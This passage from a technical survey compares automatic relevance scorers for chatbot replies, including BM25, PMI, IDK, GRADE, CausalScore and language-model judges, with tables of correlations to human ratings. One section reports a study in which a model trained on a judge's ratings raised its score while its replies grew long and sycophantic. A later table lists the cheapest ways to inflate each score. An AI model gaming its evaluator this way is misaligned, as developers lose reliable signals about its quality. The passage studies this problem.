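IDF does much the same for single words. Take the event that a reply contains "greyhound", given that the input does. In the invented collection used for BM25, 10 of 10,000 replies contain the word. If one in five replies to a message about a greyhound repeats it, the PMI is

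$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001} = \ln 0.2 + \ln\frac{10{,}000}{10} = -1.61 + 6.91 = 5.30$$

The second term nearly equals the word's IDF of 6.86. If people repeated every word of a message equally often, the first term would be the same for all words, and PMI would rank shared words in the same order as IDF. BM25 is therefore a rough mutual-information score that counts only exact repetitions. PMI can also be high for words that the input doesn't contain. If "racers" occurs in 1 of 50 replies to messages about greyhounds and in 1 of 5,000 replies overall, its PMI is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, which raises reply D's score.

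Like BM25, PMI scores a reply too highly when it echoes the message. People rarely repeat a message word for word, but they are far less likely to give the same sentence as a reply to anything else. If the echo has a probability of one in a million after the greyhound message and one in $10^{20}$ otherwise, its PMI is about 32. Reply D might have a probability of one in $10^{12}$ after the message and one in $10^{16}$ otherwise, for a PMI of about 9.

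Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, tried a related quantity on 455 rated replies. They started from FED, a score that uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations, to estimate how likely the next speaker is to say something like "That's really interesting!" They replaced the plain likelihood with

$$\text{C-PMI}(c, r \mid h) = \log \frac{p(c, r, h)\, p(h)}{p(c, h)\, p(r, h)}$$

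where *h* is the follow-up remark. This measures how strongly the input and the reply depend on each other once the remark is fixed. Averaged over eight qualities, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.147 to 0.239. The largest gains were on how engaging, fluent and interesting a reply was. On relevance, the correlation went from 0.134 to 0.128.

### How well the scorers transfer to new data

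Researchers usually test a new scorer on ratings they collected themselves, so published correlations are hard to compare. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022) tested earlier relevance scorers on four sets of human relevance ratings in *Relevance in Dialogue* and found that the results depended heavily on the set.

| Score | Film dialogues | Topical-Chat | DailyDialog | Meena and Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
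| Cosine similarity of input and reply | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Probability of the reply given the input, from GPT-2 | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Probability of follow-ups such as "Why are you changing the topic?", from DialoGPT | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.15 |
| BERT trained on film dialogues with random negatives | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| GRADE, a topic-graph scorer trained on DailyDialog | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
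| Their own score, IDK | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

These are Spearman correlations. The DailyDialog ratings came from the same researchers as the GPT-2 score, and the ratings of the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku came from the same researchers as the DialoGPT score. Each score did well on the ratings its own researchers had collected and poorly on other ratings.

The sets also differ in how bad the bad replies are. Half of the film replies are random, and the DailyDialog replies come from an older, weaker kind of neural network. On the other two sets, which contain replies from humans and better chatbots, no score in the study exceeded 0.32. Scorers that mainly detect topic would produce this pattern. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that the raters' agreement on relevance was 0.84 for the film dialogues, so scorers have some room to improve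 there too.

The IDK metric is named after "I don't know", the only negative example used to train it. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz took 3,750 unannotated dialogues, used the real replies as positive examples and paired the same inputs with "i don't know" as negative ones. They left BERT unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of the 768 numbers it computes to predict whether one sentence follows another, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.

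One negative example is enough because BERT had already done much of the learning. Its original training included telling real next sentences from random ones, and on three text collections it did this just as well with only seven of the 768 numbers. IDK therefore only has to find the right direction among a few useful numbers. Replacing "i don't know" with random replies raised the correlation on films from 0.58 to 0.61 and lowered it on Meena and Mitsuku from 0.24 to 0.17.

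Training IDK on Topical-Chat instead of films hardly changed its results, so it is attractive to developers with little data. Its ratio of best to worst correlation was 3.9, compared with 6.2 for the steadiest earlier score. But IDK is trained to give "I don't know" a score near 0 after any input, even a question it answers honestly. Modifying the training goal did not help. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz recommend IDK for quick experiments during development but not for final comparisons, where it could favour chatbots built on the same BERT model. They also advise developers to collect some of their own human relevance ratings before choosing a score.

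Yeh and colleagues made a broader comparison of 23 scores on ten datasets in 2021. This table gives Spearman correlations with overall quality on the six datasets that have references.

| Score | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
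| RUBER | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| USL-H | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Average of all the scores | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Five different individual scores came first across the six datasets. The trained scorers generally beat BLEU and BERTScore, except on Twitter, where the replies came from simple chatbots. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap is enough to catch replies made of irrelevant words, but not to rank good ones. USR did best on Topical-Chat, which its developers had trained it on, and GRADE did best on data its developers had collected.

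The trained scorers also did worse on replies from better chatbots. On 200 DailyDialog replies rated for how well they fit the conversation, GRADE, DEB and USR had correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. On the Meena and Mitsuku data, their correlations with overall quality were between 0.12 and 0.19. The quality of the chatbots is probably not the only cause of the drop, because the two datasets were rated for different qualities and the Meena and Mitsuku conversations are much longer, averaging about 12 turns. Meena and Mitsuku are also far behind current chatbots.

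### Blending scores

A blend combines several scores into one number. RUBER first puts both of its scores on the same scale:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the scorer gave. Tao and colleagues then tried combining the two scores by taking the smaller, the larger, or one of two kinds of average. Taking the larger worked worst, because a bad reply then gets a high score if either scorer rates it highly. The other three gave similar results.

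Invented scores for three of the greyhound replies show what blending does to relevance.

| Reply | Input scorer | Reference scorer | Smaller | Average | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (treats) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| B (tyres) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| D (racers) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The input scorer alone puts the replies in a sensible order. Averaging brings back the reference's mistake and ranks B above D.

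Published evidence on this kind of blend is mixed. Blending raised RUBER's correlation from 0.43 to 0.46 on one chatbot. But when Ghazarian and colleagues added a reference scorer to their best input scorer, the correlation fell from 0.55 to between 0.05 and 0.49, depending on how they combined the two. They suspected that differences in language or data explained the conflicting results. A stronger input scorer also benefits less from being combined with a weak scorer.

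Blending works better when the scores measure different things and the goal is overall quality. In the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, a plain average of all the scores beat every individual score on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat and came close to the best on ConvAI2. *MME-CRS* weights its parts according to how well each one tracks each quality on development data. If scorer *k* has a correlation $\rho_k$ with the quality, its weight is

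$$w_k = \frac{\rho_k^{\,2}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\,2}}$$

with negative correlations set to 0. Squaring gives more weight to the better scorers. A scorer with a correlation of 0.4 gets four times the weight of one with 0.2. These weights need human ratings, though only a few hundred per dataset. By the same reasoning, adding BM25 to a scorer trained on random pairs may gain little, since both mainly detect topic.

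### CausalScore

Feng and colleagues instead consider a reply relevant if earlier turns caused it, meaning that the speaker would have said something else without them. For example, when a man asks about the rent of a flat, his question causes the answer that it is $200 a month.

CausalScore uses two classifiers built on RoBERTa. The first estimates the probability $p(c_i, r)$ that reply $r$ depends on an earlier turn $c_i$, and the program keeps the set $U$ of turns with a probability above 0.5. The second estimates the probability $p(c_i, c_j, r)$ that the reply still depends on $c_i$ once another turn $c_j$ is taken into account. This removes turns that only seem connected to the reply because they resemble the turn that really prompted it. The score averages the two kinds of evidence:

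$$\text{CausalScore} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i} p(c_i, r) + \frac{1}{|U_2|}\sum_{i \ne j} p(c_i, c_j, r)\right)$$

where $U_2$ is the set of pairs of turns from $U$. The method has a link to mutual information, because the conditional mutual information of two variables is zero exactly when they are independent given a third. With a single message as the input, as in the greyhound example, there are no pairs and the second half of the formula is undefined.

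Unlike RUBER, CausalScore needs human annotation. Annotators marked which earlier turns caused the reply in 2,444 examples. For the test, each of 300 conversations had four replies, one from a person and three from chatbots, and people compared these in pairs. The table gives Spearman correlations with their judgements of relevance on conversations from English exams (DREAM), emotional support (ESConv) and long-running chats (MSC).

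| Score | DREAM | ESConv | MSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.018 | −0.065 | 0.065 |
| BERTScore | −0.010 | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| GRADE | −0.005 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.024 | −0.018 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.038 | −0.023 | 0.083 |
| CausalScore | 0.334 | 0.343 | 0.308 |

CausalScore is the only one clearly above zero. The test contains no random replies, and the chatbots write fluently, so a scorer that detects only topic has little basis for telling the replies apart. The comparison favours CausalScore, whose training examples came from the same three collections. But GRADE stayed near zero even after the researchers retrained it on these collections.

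Much of the result depends on the annotation. The researchers also trained the second classifier without it, using the two most recent turns as positive examples and random turns as negative ones. When they scored replies with that classifier alone, the correlation on DREAM was 0.128, compared with 0.303 when it was trained on the annotated examples. They attribute the lower correlation to noise in the unannotated examples, since only about 40% of next-to-last turns had caused the reply.

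In the conversation about the flat, CausalScore gave 0.602 to the reply that admitted not knowing the rent and 0.557 to the one that offered a viewing instead. People ranked the replies in the same order, but the gap between the scores is small given how differently they judged the two.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge needs no training on pairs of inputs and replies. The developer writes instructions that define relevance, adds the input and the reply, and asks a large language model for a rating.

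*M3-DuplexBench* (July 2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, gives a language-model judge the user's current utterance and the system's response and has it score the response 0, 1 or 2. A response gets 2 if it is relevant and responsive, 1 if it is partially relevant, "vague, generic, or incomplete", and 0 if it is unrelated or not meaningful. The prompt excludes factual correctness from the score, so a relevant response with the wrong figure for the rent should still get 2.

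On this scale, greyhound replies A and D should score 2 and B should score 0. E, the awkward case, gets 1 because it is generic. The echo is less clear. A strict judge could rate it not meaningful and a lenient one partially relevant, so a developer who cares about echoes would have to add a line about them.

The relevance prompt includes only the current utterance. If the greyhound's owner added "Only going up, though", nothing in the prompt would show that she was talking about a dog on the stairs. A separate prompt includes the earlier conversation, but it is used to check whether the system is consistent with its own previous statements. A developer who wants to measure relevance to the whole conversation has to add the history to the relevance prompt.

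Evidence is mixed on how well judges track human ratings of relevance. In Feng and colleagues' test, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did no better than BERTScore. In the conversation about the flat, GPT-4 gave the recorded human reply 5 out of 5 and each of the three chatbot replies 1, including the one that people scored 8 out of 9. A five-point scale produces many ties like these, which lower the correlation. Those models are now several generations old. The more recent *DRE* found much higher correlations for scorers based on language models, though it also proposes such a scorer. In Krishnappa and colleagues' test, judges easily told true answers from mismatched ones, but the test had no human ratings to show whether they were right to rate longer answers as more relevant.

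A chatbot trained on a judge's ratings can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small model, Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, was trained to continue everyday conversations, and another copy of the same model judged its replies. For each input, the researchers sampled 16 replies, had the judge rate them and trained the model towards the better-rated ones.

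The judge's rating rose steadily, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the version that reasoned before replying and 1.4 for the version that didn't, but the replies became less human. Two people compared model replies with recorded human ones, without knowing which was which, and picked the more natural and appropriate reply. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons, a model trained directly on real human replies won 47.25%, and the models trained on the judge won none. The replies from the judge-trained models were long and full of needless affirmations.

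This judge rated how similar the reply was in meaning to the recorded one and how much of the recorded one's information it contained, not whether it was relevant to the input. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed poorly with human annotators on two qualities, intention and style, but neither of those is relevance. So the study doesn't show that relevance judges are inaccurate, but it does show that a chatbot can raise a judge's rating while people come to like its replies less. A relevance prompt offers no obvious protection against that.

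### Trained scorers and judges compared with BM25

| | BM25 | Scorer trained on random pairs | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A collection of replies to count words in | A pretrained network and thousands to millions of conversations | A large language model and a prompt |
| Cost per reply | Negligible | One run of a small network | One run of a large model |
| Can a developer see why a reply got its score? | Yes, word by word | No | Only through the judge's own explanation, which may not be the real reason |
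| What makes results differ between laboratories | Word splitting, word counts, settings | Training data, random negatives, network | Model version, prompt, randomness in the output |
| Can it credit reply D? | No | Yes, if it has learned the connection | Yes |
| Cheapest way to raise the score | Repeat the input's rare words | Stay on topic, or resemble the scorer's training data | Write longer, more agreeable replies |

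The data and compute required vary within each column. IDK needs 3,750 dialogues and a weighted sum, while RUBER used more than a million pairs. Ren and colleagues report that their score takes about twice as long as the one it replaces. For a conversation with ten earlier turns that pass its first test, CausalScore could need ten runs of one classifier and up to 90 of the other. These methods need little compute compared with a judge built on a large model, but a developer who scores 100,000 replies after every change to the training settings will notice the running time. BM25 would score that many replies in minutes on an ordinary computer.

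Trained scorers are reproducible only if their developers release them. Yeh and colleagues had to train RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE themselves because nobody had released the trained models, and they left out several other scores because they lacked the code. Their RUBER had slightly negative correlations on three of the six datasets with references. A released scorer is a fixed file that gives the same result every time. A judge can last just as long if its model is openly available and someone keeps a copy.

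Transparency matters most when a score is wrong. A developer who sees that BM25 gave D a 0 can find out why in seconds and decide how much weight to put on it. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz concede that it is hard to know what the trained scorers measure, and that the only strong evidence that they measure relevance is their correlation with human ratings. For a scorer whose correlation falls from 0.70 on one dataset to 0.00 on another, that evidence doesn't apply to new data.

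A trained scorer can also favour a chatbot that resembles it. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz describe an extreme case in which a chatbot memorises its training replies word for word and a scorer trained on the same data accepts only those. They suggest training the two on separate conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that USR may similarly favour chatbots close to it in design, and say that developers should not use it to claim that one system is better than another. BM25 has no training data, so it cannot overlap with a chatbot in this way. A chatbot can still exploit BM25 by repeating the input, but a developer can catch that more easily than a reply that exploits a judge's biases.
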